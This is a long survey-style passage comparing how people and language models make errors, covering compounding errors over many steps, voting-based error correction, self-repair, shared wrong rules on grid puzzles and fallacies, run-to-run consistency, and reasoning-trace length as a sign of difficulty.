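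The handbook gave no data for its values of $a$. Yang and Park estimated some from students starting up a simulated reactor, and their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%. Each estimate comes from at most 16 trials, and students failed both actions in only one or two of them. Yang and Park also assumed that $k$ was 0.001, although the students failed the first action of a pair in 6% to 33% of trials. A more realistic $k$ would reduce the estimates. A weak student may also fail both actions without either failure affecting the other. Sinha and colleagues avoided that problem by choosing which earlier answers were wrong, so the evidence for self-conditioning is stronger in models than in people. People also often slow down after noticing an error, which may help prevent the next one.

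### How far models get

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single reply while getting at least 80% of the final totals right. The 2025 results were 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without reasoning, even very large models could do no more than six additions.

Under the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 additions and Gemini's to one in 540. Both rates are well below the 1% to 5% typical of people building spreadsheets, although writing a spreadsheet formula is harder than adding a number.

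Those counts are more than a year old, and the newer evidence comes from other tasks. In Cheng and Ling's sliding-puzzle study, Astra produced 240 plans of about 126 moves each for the 80 longest boards. None of those roughly 30,000 moves was illegal, so Astra's rate of illegal moves on these boards is probably below one in 10,000. That rate covers only the finished plans, and Astra may have made and corrected errors while reasoning.

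The decline still returns when the steps are harder. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for 3D scenes in which each stage must trigger the next. GPT-6 Astra's score on scenes with 13 steps was roughly a fifth of its score on short ones. Its score dropped much less when it worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool.

### Long problems go wrong early

Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi (2025) found in *seqBench* that a model is more likely to make a mistake at step 5 of a long problem than at step 5 of a short one, which would not happen if every step carried the same risk. Their problems describe a maze in plain sentences, and the model has to list the actions that lead to the goal, including collecting keys for locked doors.

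At first sight, the results seem to show errors compounding, because success falls exponentially with the number of actions $L$, following $e^{-L/L_0}$. The constant $L_0$ ranged from 1.6 for a small Llama model to about 86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which would mean that Gemini makes an error on roughly 1.2% of actions. GPT-5 showed the same kind of decline.

But the error rate was not constant. A model was substantially more likely to make its first error at step 5 if the whole problem took 80 steps than if it took 20. So the formula can fit a curve well even when one of its main assumptions is false.

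Ramezanali and colleagues suggest that the complexity of the whole problem affects the model's reasoning from the outset. Another possible, more ordinary explanation is that early steps are harder in longer problems, because nobody gave these models a plan and the right early action in a long maze may depend on where a distant key lies. If so, many of these errors are planning mistakes, whereas the errors in the running sum were slips.

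The types of error fit this interpretation. Llama 4 Maverick, the model that Ramezanali and colleagues examined most closely, mostly left out necessary actions and seldom invented rooms or actions. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes failed to fetch a key it would need later.

People leave things out too. In one experiment that Panko describes, participants had to work out the cost of building two walls from a sentence that gave the crew size, the number of days and the hours per day. Omissions made up 53% of their errors, and nearly all of these left out one of those three numbers. Panko attributes the omissions to overloaded memory, which makes them lapses. That explanation fits a model less well when it has been given the whole maze, since the location of the key is still in the text.

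### Removing the history

If the record of its earlier steps causes a model to make errors, one remedy is to leave that record out of the prompt. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this to the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle at the centre of the Apple dispute. The system solved the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without any errors. Each request to the model covered one move and contained only the information needed for that move.

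Isolation alone would not have been enough, because a 1% error rate would still end the average run after about 100 moves. The system therefore put each move to a vote. It kept asking until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of every other, and it discarded badly formed responses. If each vote is right with probability $p$, and there is only one wrong alternative, the right move wins with probability

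$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

If $p = 0.99$, a lead of three votes leaves about one wrong move in 970,000, which gives a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error. A lead of four raises that chance to 99%. Small models without reasoning were good enough for this.

Voting only works when the right answer is the model's most common one. If a model gets a step right 40% of the time and always makes the same error otherwise, requiring an answer to lead by three votes reduces accuracy on that step to 23%.

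Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found in *LEAD* that errors were concentrated in a few steps of Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of $n$ pieces have to swap places on a line. The solution takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves, and the prompt contained the strategy. The models rarely made mistakes on most moves, but on a few the error rate was above 50%, and those few determined the outcome. With isolated steps and voting, GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort solved the puzzle in 96% of runs with 16 pieces per side but in none with 15. A constant error rate can't explain this result, because the 15-piece version takes fewer moves.

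Showing the model only the current position made errors harder to recover from, because the model could not tell that its previous move was wrong and carried on from there. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck. When the votes disagree, they ask for the next eight moves instead of one. A bad move may then lead to a contradiction a few moves later, and the model can revise it within the same reply. With 13 pieces a side, this raised o4-mini's success rate from zero to 76%. They also found that GPT-5.2 was much more reliable over the following moves if its first one was right. The history of earlier moves, which can spread errors, can therefore also help a model stay accurate when those moves are right.

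Human checkers have the same problem as the votes. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) asked 60 students to look for eight errors planted in a spreadsheet. Working alone, they caught 63%. If their misses were unrelated, two students together would catch 86% and three 95%.

Real teams fall short of such figures. In Panko's 2008 review, software inspectors working alone found 40% to 60% of errors, and groups found 70% to 80%. His 2016 paper gives a lower range for lone inspectors, 20% to 40%. The Society of Actuaries (2008), again drawing on Panko's research, reports no significant gain from working in pairs but a two-thirds improvement in groups of four.

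Part of the reason is that some errors are hard for nearly everyone to find. In a study of experienced spreadsheet developers that Panko cites, three of the 14 errors were each found by fewer than 10% of participants, and nobody found all 14. Adding more people who miss the same errors doesn't help much, just as taking more votes from a model doesn't help on the steps that are hard for it.

A colleague's check can also lose its value if the colleague already knows the first person's answer. The safety website Human Reliability (2024) distinguishes independent checks from primed ones, in which the first checker passes on information that can bias the second. Priming leads to confirmation bias, so the second checker finds fewer errors. Hospitals often require independent checks, but intensive-care nurses in one study described practical obstacles to them, including the ward's layout.

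### Noticing and repairing

The best direct evidence on how people repair their own errors comes from a small experiment reported in *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving* (Allwood and Montgomery, 1982). Participants thought aloud while solving two statistics problems. They made 56 errors and noticed 25 (45%). Instructions to check each substep eliminated nine more. People most often noticed an error because a calculation had produced an extreme value.

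An error that leads to a believable number gives no warning. In work on mathematical problems that Panko describes, Allwood saw students go back when they felt that something was wrong. They also sometimes rechecked their work as a precaution, and those routine checks often caught errors they had not suspected.

People catch some kinds of error far more often than others. By Panko's rough figures for spreadsheets, they catch 85% to 99% of slips such as typing errors, 40% to 60% of wrong formulas, and almost no faults in the spreadsheet's overall model, such as a missing cost.

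*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides self-correction by language models into three tasks: noticing that a solution is wrong, finding the first bad step, and repairing it. Small models have trouble with all three. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) tested four open models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and concluded that the main obstacle was noticing errors in the middle of a solution. Yet even when the error had already been located, the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems. They rarely expressed uncertainty themselves, but inserting an expression of uncertainty into their reasoning steered them away from wrong paths.

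Reasoning models are better at recovering from errors. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in the reasoning traces of models solving mathematics problems. Even the small Qwen3-4B explicitly backtracked and recovered in 43% of the easier problems and 82% of the harder ones.

Models from DeepSeek's R1 family openly corrected a planted error in fewer than 6% of the easier problems, but in 55% to 78% of cases they gave the right final answer while the error stayed in the trace. After further tests, the experimenters ruled out the possibilities that the models had memorised the answers or were ignoring the trace. An uncorrected error followed by a correct answer is close to the reverse of a human slip.

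Planted errors may be easier to spot than a model's own because the model wasn't inclined to make them. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), for example, training models to announce and correct planted errors did not teach them to correct their own reliably.

Models recover less often from natural errors. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) counted how many attempts with at least one reasoning failure still ended in the right answer. On a set of visual puzzles, reasoning models recovered 23% of the time, at least twice as often as models trained to answer directly, but on a test of verbal logic the direct models recovered more often. Some of the reasoning models' advantage elsewhere came from making fewer errors to begin with.

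These rates can't be compared directly with Allwood and Montgomery's 45%, which measures errors noticed rather than problems solved. They do show that some reasoning models recover from their errors, though small models generally don't on long tasks. *ReflectPO* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B as an agent on two tests that required calling software tools over many turns. The model made errors in 79% of runs on one test and 96% on the other, and did not consistently repair them.

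How errors build up depends on the task as much as on the model. A wrong total in the running sum can't be undone, but an agent on the web can usually go back a page. In *Odysseys* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 44.5% on hard web tasks when it could take 100 steps and 76.5% when it could take 200. Under the compounding formula, extra steps can only add failures, but here they gave the model time to finish. Its remaining failures were often of a different kind. For example, when asked to plan a birthday weekend in New York, it spent 140 steps comparing hotel rates and ran out before writing the plan.

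The research covered by the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) has not settled whether self-repair will keep improving as models do. The survey cites a well-known finding that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by correcting it without outside feedback, and can make it worse. It also discusses the Error Depth Hypothesis, which proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are especially hard to find by rereading. Stronger models would then resemble Panko's spreadsheet builders, who catch their typing errors but overlook the missing cost. The hypothesis is still closer to a conjecture than a finding, because the experiments behind it covered only three models and school-level word problems.

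## Which problems and which wrong rules people and models share

Research from 2025 and 2026 found that when people and models get a puzzle wrong, they often apply the same kinds of wrong rule. The research contradicts much of the popular view that model errors can turn up anywhere and follow no rule a person would recognise. People and models differ more in which problems they get wrong, and many models also fail a problem on one run and solve it on the next.

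### Working back from an answer to a rule

The most detailed evidence on wrong rules comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) took wrong answers to these puzzles and searched for the rule each solver might have followed.

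In one puzzle, the solver has to arrange four copies of the input in a square. The top-left copy stays as it is, and each copy after that, going clockwise around the square, turns a further 90 degrees. Here is a small made-up input, with letters for colours:

```
Input      Correct answer      Four plain copies
A B        A B C A             A B A B
C D        C D D B             C D C D
           B D D C             A B A B
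           A C B A             C D C D
```

A correct program for this rule needs six lines:

1. Turn the input by 90 degrees.
2. Turn the input by 180 degrees.
3. Turn the input by 270 degrees.
4. Join the input to the result of line 1, making the top half.
5. Join the result of line 3 to the result of line 2, making the bottom half.
6. Stack the top half on the bottom half.

Some participants answered with four unchanged copies of the input. The program produces the same answer if line 4 is edited to join the input to itself and line 6 to stack two copies of the top half. Lines 1, 2, 3 and 5 then have no effect on the result and can be removed. The remaining two lines repeat the input four times, which is plausibly what those participants did. Others reflected the copies instead of turning them, or applied the right rule to only part of the input.

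LeGris and colleagues automated this search. For each wrong answer, they gave a Gemini model the puzzle, that answer and a correct program, and asked it to edit the program to produce the wrong answer. The model proposed 15 sets of edits, with a limit of two, four or eight changed lines. Ordinary software then made the edits, removed any lines that no longer mattered and ran the new program on the test grid. They kept a program only if its output matched the wrong answer, allowing up to two mismatched cells on all but the smallest grids.

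The human data were 7,402 wrong attempts at 723 puzzles. The model data came from Qwen3.5-27B and from GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high reasoning effort, with ten attempts at each of 400 puzzles. The method reproduced 49% of the human errors and between 51% and 63% of the model errors. Small changes to the program were often not enough to reproduce a human error. A search through all 16 million possible single-line edits reproduced only 26% of the human errors on the 400 puzzles that the models also attempted, about half as many as the main method.

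The solver may have used a different rule from the one in the rebuilt program. For a typical human error, the search found two programs that fit equally well. The search could replace lines but not add them, so it probably missed wrong rules that are more elaborate than the right one. LeGris and colleagues don't report how often the method could rebuild an arbitrary grid that no solver had produced, which would help in judging whether 49% is high. The other half of the errors may follow rules further from the right one, or no coherent rule.

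Before the search, they discarded blank answers, copies of grids already on the screen, and answers with only one or two wrong cells. In James Reason's terms, this was an attempt to exclude slips and study mistakes. Answers with one or two wrong cells made up about 4% of people's wrong answers and 11% of Qwen3.5-27B's. The model's near misses can't be misclicks, as a person's can, so they must have another cause. They suggest that slip-like errors are at least as common in a fairly strong model as in people.

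### Simple rules and wrong features

For both people and models, the rebuilt rules tended to be simpler than the correct ones. The method can shorten a program but never lengthen it, so LeGris and colleagues also ran it on correct answers as a baseline. Compared with that baseline, the programs for human errors were about 14 percentage points shorter. Those for model errors were 15 to almost 25 points shorter, with the largest difference for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort.

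The model used cruder rules when it reasoned less, which is useful evidence because the model stayed the same. LeGris and colleagues compare this shift to satisficing, the psychologists' term for settling for a good enough option instead of searching for the best one.

In a second puzzle, the solver has to colour the least common shape red and all the others blue. In the first two examples, the least common shape is also the one furthest to the right. The most frequent wrong answer fits the rule "colour the rightmost shape red", which works for those two examples but fails on the third, so a solver who checked only the first two would have no reason to doubt it.

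Only about 23% of the rebuilt human errors fit even one of the examples the person had seen. For the models, the share ranged from about 16% for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort to 41% for Qwen3.5-27B. Most of the rebuilt rules, whether from people or models, therefore contradict every example in the puzzle. Checking any one example would have exposed these rules, so stopping too early can't be the whole explanation.

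The most common error was choosing a suitable operation but basing it on the wrong feature, such as a shape's position instead of its rarity. This accounted for 45% of reconstructed human errors. On the 56 puzzles that people and every model configuration got wrong, it accounted for 43% to 64% of the models' errors. These percentages are rough because a Gemini model assigned the labels, and the whole procedure recovered the right label at most 76% of the time in a test on planted errors.

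LeGris and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors by the edits in the rebuilt programs. Given one of each from the same puzzle, the classifiers identified the model's error 65% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People more often left out a single drawing or colouring step, while models more often added unnecessary arithmetic. For the two configurations that solved more puzzles than people did, the classifiers did not reliably beat guessing.

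That result would have been surprising a few years ago. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports that people scored 91% and GPT-4 scored 25% on a set of deliberately easy grid puzzles. LeGris and colleagues conclude that newer reasoning models make more systematic errors than earlier studies had found, but they tested medium-sized open models. The strongest models now solve nearly all of these puzzles, and their few remaining errors could be of a different kind.

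### Models and human fallacies

Another way to test for human-like errors is to predict them. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, used the erotetic theory of reasoning, which treats reasoning as a search for answers to questions. According to the theory, people keep several possible answers in mind and drop those that don't seem to match new information. This saves effort, but people sometimes drop an answer too soon.

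In one reasoning problem, either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Sally has a king, and people are asked whether it follows that Mary has an ace. In data that Richardson and colleagues cite, 60% said yes. Sally's king matches the first possibility, so they dropped the second. But John could have a queen and someone else a jack while Sally has a king, so Mary need not have an ace.

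Richardson and colleagues used a computer version of the theory to generate 383 problems, each with a fallacy that the theory predicts people will find tempting. They set the problems in invented scenarios, such as an alchemist studying strange substances, so that models could not recall the answers. They then asked 38 models what followed, if anything, and used a program to check each conclusion.

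Richardson and colleagues found that models with higher ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, were no better at these problems, but a larger share of their errors were the predicted fallacies (a modest correlation of 0.36). Changing the order of the premises, which often protects people from such fallacies, also helped most of the models. It turned between 20% and 88% of the fallacies into correct answers, depending on the model, though some of those answers might have changed on a rerun with the premises in their original order.

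The models date from early 2025 or before, and reasoning models could use only 2,400 tokens to think. The study had no new human participants, so "human-like" here means "predicted by a theory of human reasoning". It also can't show how common these fallacies are in ordinary use, because every problem was meant to elicit one. It does count against the idea that a model's errors become less human as the model improves. Richardson and colleagues mention one possible reason, which is that stronger models have learned from more human reasoning, including its fallacies.

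### Everyday cause and effect

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, compared people and models on 433 short two-choice questions about everyday situations. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the person or model must choose whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The expected answer is "colder", because the soup isn't on the stove. These questions take only a step or two, so they test individual reasoning steps more than the ability to combine many of them.

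The 142 participants got 71% right, and their errors depended on details that shouldn't matter. If a city is north of Ali, it is still north of Ali after Ali turns around. People were right 64% of the time about cities and other distant places, but 58% of the time about nearby objects such as a painting. Across question types, the accuracy of Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, correlated with people's at 0.89. The pattern was weaker across the 46 models that Studdiford and Lupyan tested.

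Some of these human "errors" are debatable. In a follow-up, 79% of people said that coffee on a table would get colder when Ali turned on the stove, but fewer than 1% said so of stew. Readers may well have made the usual assumption that Ali was about to heat the stew. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that the questions are somewhat ambiguous. Even so, it is striking that the models' answers reflected the same assumptions as people's.

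The most accurate models resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, and both avoided many of the errors people made. Gemma-4-12B, which matched people best, scored only 61%.

This is compatible with Richardson and colleagues' finding of more human-like errors in stronger models, because the two studies measure different things. Studdiford and Lupyan compare which questions people and models get right, and a model that makes few errors can't match people's pattern closely. Richardson and colleagues look only at the wrong answers and classify them. A model can therefore become less like people in how often and where it fails while its remaining errors become more like theirs. The grid puzzle results also fit this, since the errors of the more accurate configurations were the hardest to tell from people's.

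Studdiford and Lupyan also examined the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Some heads responded mainly to the objects in a question, such as a painting or a mountain, and others to the relation between them, such as north or south. Switching off the object heads made the models' answers much less like people's, while switching off the relation heads had less effect. Studdiford and Lupyan argue that people and models both rely heavily on matching familiar patterns. The experiment supports this for the models, but the only evidence for people is that they behave similarly.

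### Different problems are hard

People and models can share a kind of wrong rule but differ in which problems they fail. LeGris and colleagues ranked the 400 grid puzzles by how often people solved them and by how often each model configuration did. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The correlation was only 0.30 to 0.34 between people and models, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between different model configurations.

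The second range probably exaggerates how much models have in common, because three of the four configurations were the same model at different levels of effort. The first is hard to interpret because the study doesn't report how well two groups of people would agree with each other. But *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for word puzzles. Models agreed with one another about which puzzles were hard more than any of them agreed with people. For example, about 83% of people found the word "loll", but the models missed it 98% of the time.

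In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found a much sharper difference between people and models on elementary tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Across 19 types of task, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were easy for people but among the models' weakest tasks.

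Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four runs, so this doesn't mean that human difficulty generally predicts model success. They acknowledge that questions chosen this way can't show how often models fail at simple tasks in general.

Selecting questions that models get wrong may also have helped produce the negative correlation. Models rarely fail at short deductions, so a deduction that they get wrong probably has to be fiddly, which makes it harder for people too. A counting question needs only a few overlapping objects for a model to get it wrong, and people can count those at a glance. The selection would therefore lower human scores in the categories where models are strong. The correlation could then be negative even if human and model difficulty were unrelated, or somewhat similar, across ordinary questions.

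The comparison also calls for caution because the human scores came from 315 candidate questions, while the model scores came from the 136 that passed later checks. People worked without calculators or copy and paste, which must have hurt them on arithmetic and on editing strings of letters. About three-quarters of the models' wrong answers were errors in perceiving images, so much of the reversal reflects a difference between seeing and calculating. The reversal therefore has less bearing on chains of reasoning in plain text.

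Other kinds of tests find a positive relationship between human and model performance. *HUME* (2025), which covers language tasks that don't need multi-step reasoning, reports a correlation of 0.52. On the Dutch word puzzles in *The Shared Word* (2026), models generally did better on items that more people had solved, but the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also solved 72.5% of the 43 items that all three human judgments had missed. Most likely, people and models fail on some of the same problems, and this overlap shrinks as models learn to solve problems that people can't.

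Even in *Humanity's First Exam*, people and models made some of the same kinds of errors. When a question asked about an event that never happened, three of four people answered with the name of a real treaty. In about 8% of their wrong answers, models likewise accepted a false premise or answered the well-known version of a riddle whose wording had changed.

### Solving a problem once and solving it every time

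A model that can solve a problem may not do so on every run. Two measures capture the difference. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If a model has made $n$ attempts and $c$ of them were right, Kelly and colleagues estimate the two as follows:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

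Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs out of $n$. Suppose a model gets a question right on five of six runs. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six runs. All 15 include at least one correct run, so pass@4 is 100%. Only five leave out the failed run, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Ordinary accuracy, or pass@1, is 83%.

*Humanity's First Exam* has 136 groups of four questions. The questions in each group differ only in details such as names, layout or the order of clauses. The table's last column gives the chance that a model answers correctly on all 16 attempts at a group, four per question.

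| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | All four versions, four times each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

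*Six of the 18 models in Humanity's First Exam, each at its highest tested reasoning effort.*

The middle columns are more useful for judging whether errors are random than the last column, whose low figures Kelly and colleagues emphasise. For GPT-6.2 Astra, pass@4 and pass^4 are less than half a percentage point apart, so it nearly always gets a question right on every run or wrong on every run. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the gap is 31 points, so chance plays a large part in which questions it gets right.

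Longer tasks show the same range. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests agents on 467 tasks that require long chains of calls to other software, with each call depending on earlier ones. Every model solved between 85% and 92% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but the share solved all five times ranged from 42% to 86%. A model with a 90% chance of solving each task would solve only 59% of them five times in a row. Frontier models did far better than that. Requiring success on all five runs instead of one lowered their scores by only 2 to 4 points, compared with 26 points for GPT-5.4-mini. This means that the frontier models mostly failed on the same tasks each time.

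Inconsistency can be much worse in business workflows. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), models tried each of 507 tasks 20 times. GPT-5.2 solved 44 tasks every time, solved 386 (about three-quarters) only some of the time, and never solved 77. Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once, but its estimated rate of solving a task all 20 times was 18%. GPT-6 Astra was much more consistent than Kimi-K3, with a 58% success rate on a single attempt and an estimated 47% rate for all 20.

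More reasoning prevents some of these failures. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort in *Humanity's First Exam*, its score for 16 successes in a row rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks. Some of the failures on text procedures were plainly slips. In 42 of 132 of these failures, nearly all from small models, the response worked out the correct result and then gave a different final answer.

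Even repeatable errors can look random to an observer. In *Humanity's First Exam*, failing one version of a question was only a weak sign that a model would fail the other three. In most groups of four versions where a leading model made any errors, it went wrong on just one version and solved the other three on every run.

Yet different models often failed the same version. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with one version, which produced 78 failures in 108 runs. The other three versions together produced only 11. Something in that version must be hard for models in general, though a person would see all four as the same easy question. Shared failures also make it risky to use one model to check another.

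There is much less evidence on how consistent people are. Later in the session, Studdiford and Lupyan repeated the questions that people in a second group had got wrong. The paper gives the size of this group as 70 in one place and 49 in another. A wrong first answer multiplied the odds of a wrong second answer by about 3.8, and people wrote explanations defending their wrong answers. Human errors of this kind are therefore not just lapses of attention, which agrees with Reason's view that they take recurrent forms.

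Kelly and colleagues gave each person only one attempt at a question, so there is no human pass^4 to compare with the models'. The closest figure is the share of questions in the final test that all four people who tried them got right, which was 86 of 136, or 63%. That figure reflects differences between people as well as each person's inconsistency, and the test included only questions that at least three of the four had solved. Still, it suggests that people would also score lower if they had to be right every time. On this evidence, the weaker models' errors can fairly be called random. The strongest models tend to fail the same questions repeatedly, so "random" describes their errors poorly, although a question's topic does little to predict whether they will fail it.

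## Time spent as a sign of difficulty

If a question's topic does little to predict whether a strong model will fail it, a warning during the attempt would be valuable. In people, slowness can be such a warning. Models that answer at once largely lack an equivalent, but reasoning models write longer traces on harder problems. On at least some tasks, their failed attempts are also longer than their successful ones, whereas people's failed attempts tend to be shorter.

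### What a slow answer shows in people

People can slow down a lot on hard problems. In *Study of EEG characteristics while solving scientific problems with different mental effort*, students spent about 9 seconds on simple science problems and 35 seconds on complex ones. Even with the extra time, their accuracy fell from 96% on the simple problems to 74% on the complex ones.

Response time is an imprecise measure of difficulty because it includes more than thinking. *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) lists reading, attention and the physical movement of answering as other components, and notes that some people rush through online surveys while others deliberate. Reading alone can account for much of the time. In an experiment with short stories in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026), item length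 correlated with response time at 0.67.

A slow answer may come from someone who is struggling or from someone who is good at the task and working carefully. The eye-tracking study *Individual Differences in Problem-Solving Behavior in Reasoning Tests* found that people with higher reasoning ability studied the problem for longer before they first looked at the answer options.

People also tend to slow down just after an error, which psychologists call post-error slowing. They usually demonstrate it with a long series of quick choices, in which the response after a wrong one takes a little longer than normal. Psychologists disagree about whether the delay reflects extra caution or the distraction of noticing something unexpected. Either way, if the person noticed the error, the delay hints to an observer that the previous step went wrong. A model that returns one number per turn, as in the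 running-sum experiment, can't show this kind of delay. The studies below can't establish whether reasoning models write more right after a bad step, because they measure whole attempts.

### From seconds to tokens

Researchers compare human response time with the number of tokens in a model's reasoning trace. They don't use the model's delay in seconds because, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains, it depends more on the hardware than on how much reasoning the model does.

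De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues used this measure in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025). They gave people and reasoning models the same problems from seven tasks, ranging from arithmetic to the coloured-grid puzzles of the previous section, and compared people's response times with the length of the models' traces. Hu and Wang (2026) quote the main results for DeepSeek-R1 in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*. The correlation between trace length and human response time averaged 0.57 within a task and was 0.97 across tasks. Arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models, and the grid puzzles took the most.

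The second figure is less impressive than it looks because it rests on only seven averages, and tasks as different as sums and grid puzzles will produce a high correlation almost by themselves. The first figure, 0.57, is more useful for telling which problems in a batch are hard. A correlation of that size accounts for about a third of the variation in time between problems.

Later studies found the same link on other kinds of problems, but it was usually weaker. Arthur's 120 participants read the beginning and end of a short story and chose the better of two explanations for what happened in between. After Arthur removed the effect of text length, the correlations for seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. One trace is a noisy measure, as is one person's time, and averaging token counts over 25 runs raised the correlation for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, from 0.41 to 0.55.

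Davidson extended the comparison to judgements with no right answer, and to three closed models. Each of 1,854 people saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose the post that more clearly broke a policy on hate speech. The choice is easy if only one post contains a severe slur. When the posts were matched in this respect, people took 31% longer and the six models wrote between 51% and 306% more tokens. For single decisions, the correlation between trace length and human time was only 0.15 to 0.19. When Davidson averaged over all pairs with the same combination of slurs, the correlation rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. Trace length was therefore a much better guide to which kinds of case people find hard than to which individual cases they find hard.

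The length of a model's reasoning trace doesn't always track human response time. In *Pseudowords as probes*, Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) asked people and models which of two made-up Italian words was closer in meaning to a real one, and in a second experiment, which of two real words was closer to a made-up one. DeepSeek-R1's trace length had no reliable relation to human response time in either experiment, and o4-mini's did in only one of four conditions. With 50 items per experiment, the study could have missed a modest relation. But the models' choices in the first experiment also agreed with people's barely more often than chance.

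Together, these results suggest that trace length reflects what is hard for the model, and that it matches human time only where the same things are hard for people and models. This was the case on Arthur's stories, where people correctly answered 82.5% of the items that DeepSeek-R1 got right but only 48% of those it got wrong. On the grid puzzles, difficulty for people is only loosely related to difficulty for models, and the link between trace length and human time is also weak.

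### The cost-of-thinking debate

The 2025 result drew three critical letters in the journal that had published it, each with a different target.

In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (2026), Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues argued that if long traces reflect real effort, changing their length should change the model's accuracy. They ran the open model gpt-oss-120b on six of the tasks at several reasoning settings, including one with no trace, and accuracy barely changed on five. The model also wrote about as many tokens when adding one-digit numbers as when adding two-digit numbers, although people took longer on the two-digit sums. They suggested that harder problems come with longer worked solutions in the training data, and that the models simply reproduce this pattern.

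In a letter, Yueqing Hu questioned whether the tokens record any computation. They might be "performative scaffolding", text that shapes the words that follow without reporting how the model reached its answer. Some evidence supports this view. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the steps in a trace had minimal causal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* used probes, small programs that read a model's internal state, and found that models sometimes keep writing after they have in effect settled on an answer. Stopping them at that point cut token use by up to 68% with little loss of accuracy.

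Marin Dujmović compared a bird with a car to make a more general point, that two systems can behave alike without working alike.

De Varda and colleagues conceded most of Dujmović's point in their replies, as Hu and Wang and Davidson describe them. They said their claim concerned how much effort each problem requires of people and models, and left open how either does the work. They replied to Hu that a trace's length can track human effort even if the trace is not a faithful record. They replied to Vankov and colleagues that traces are linked to accuracy and capture the main dimensions of a problem's complexity.

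The test by Vankov and colleagues provides evidence about their six tasks, but it doesn't show that reasoning length never matters. On the mathematical and symbolic questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, for example, higher effort made Gemini 4 Carbon much more consistent. Vankov and colleagues' training explanation also has a problem. Hu and Wang cite experiments in which small models learned to reason by imitating the traces of larger ones. The correlation with human time was 0.64 for the larger models and 0.34 for their imitators. If imitation produced the match, we would expect models trained by imitation to show it at least as well.

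Hu and Wang (the same Hu as in the letter) then tested whether the match depends on the effort setting. They ran two gpt-oss models at low, medium and high effort on six tasks. The average correlation with human time was almost the same at each level. They then computed Bayes factors, here the probability of the data if effort changes the correlation, divided by their probability if it doesn't. The three comparisons gave 0.41, 0.42 and 0.43. A factor of 0.42 means that the data are about 2.4 times as likely if effort makes no difference. By convention, anything between 1/3 and 3 is inconclusive, so the results lean towards no effect without establishing it. Each comparison used only 12 pairs of correlations.

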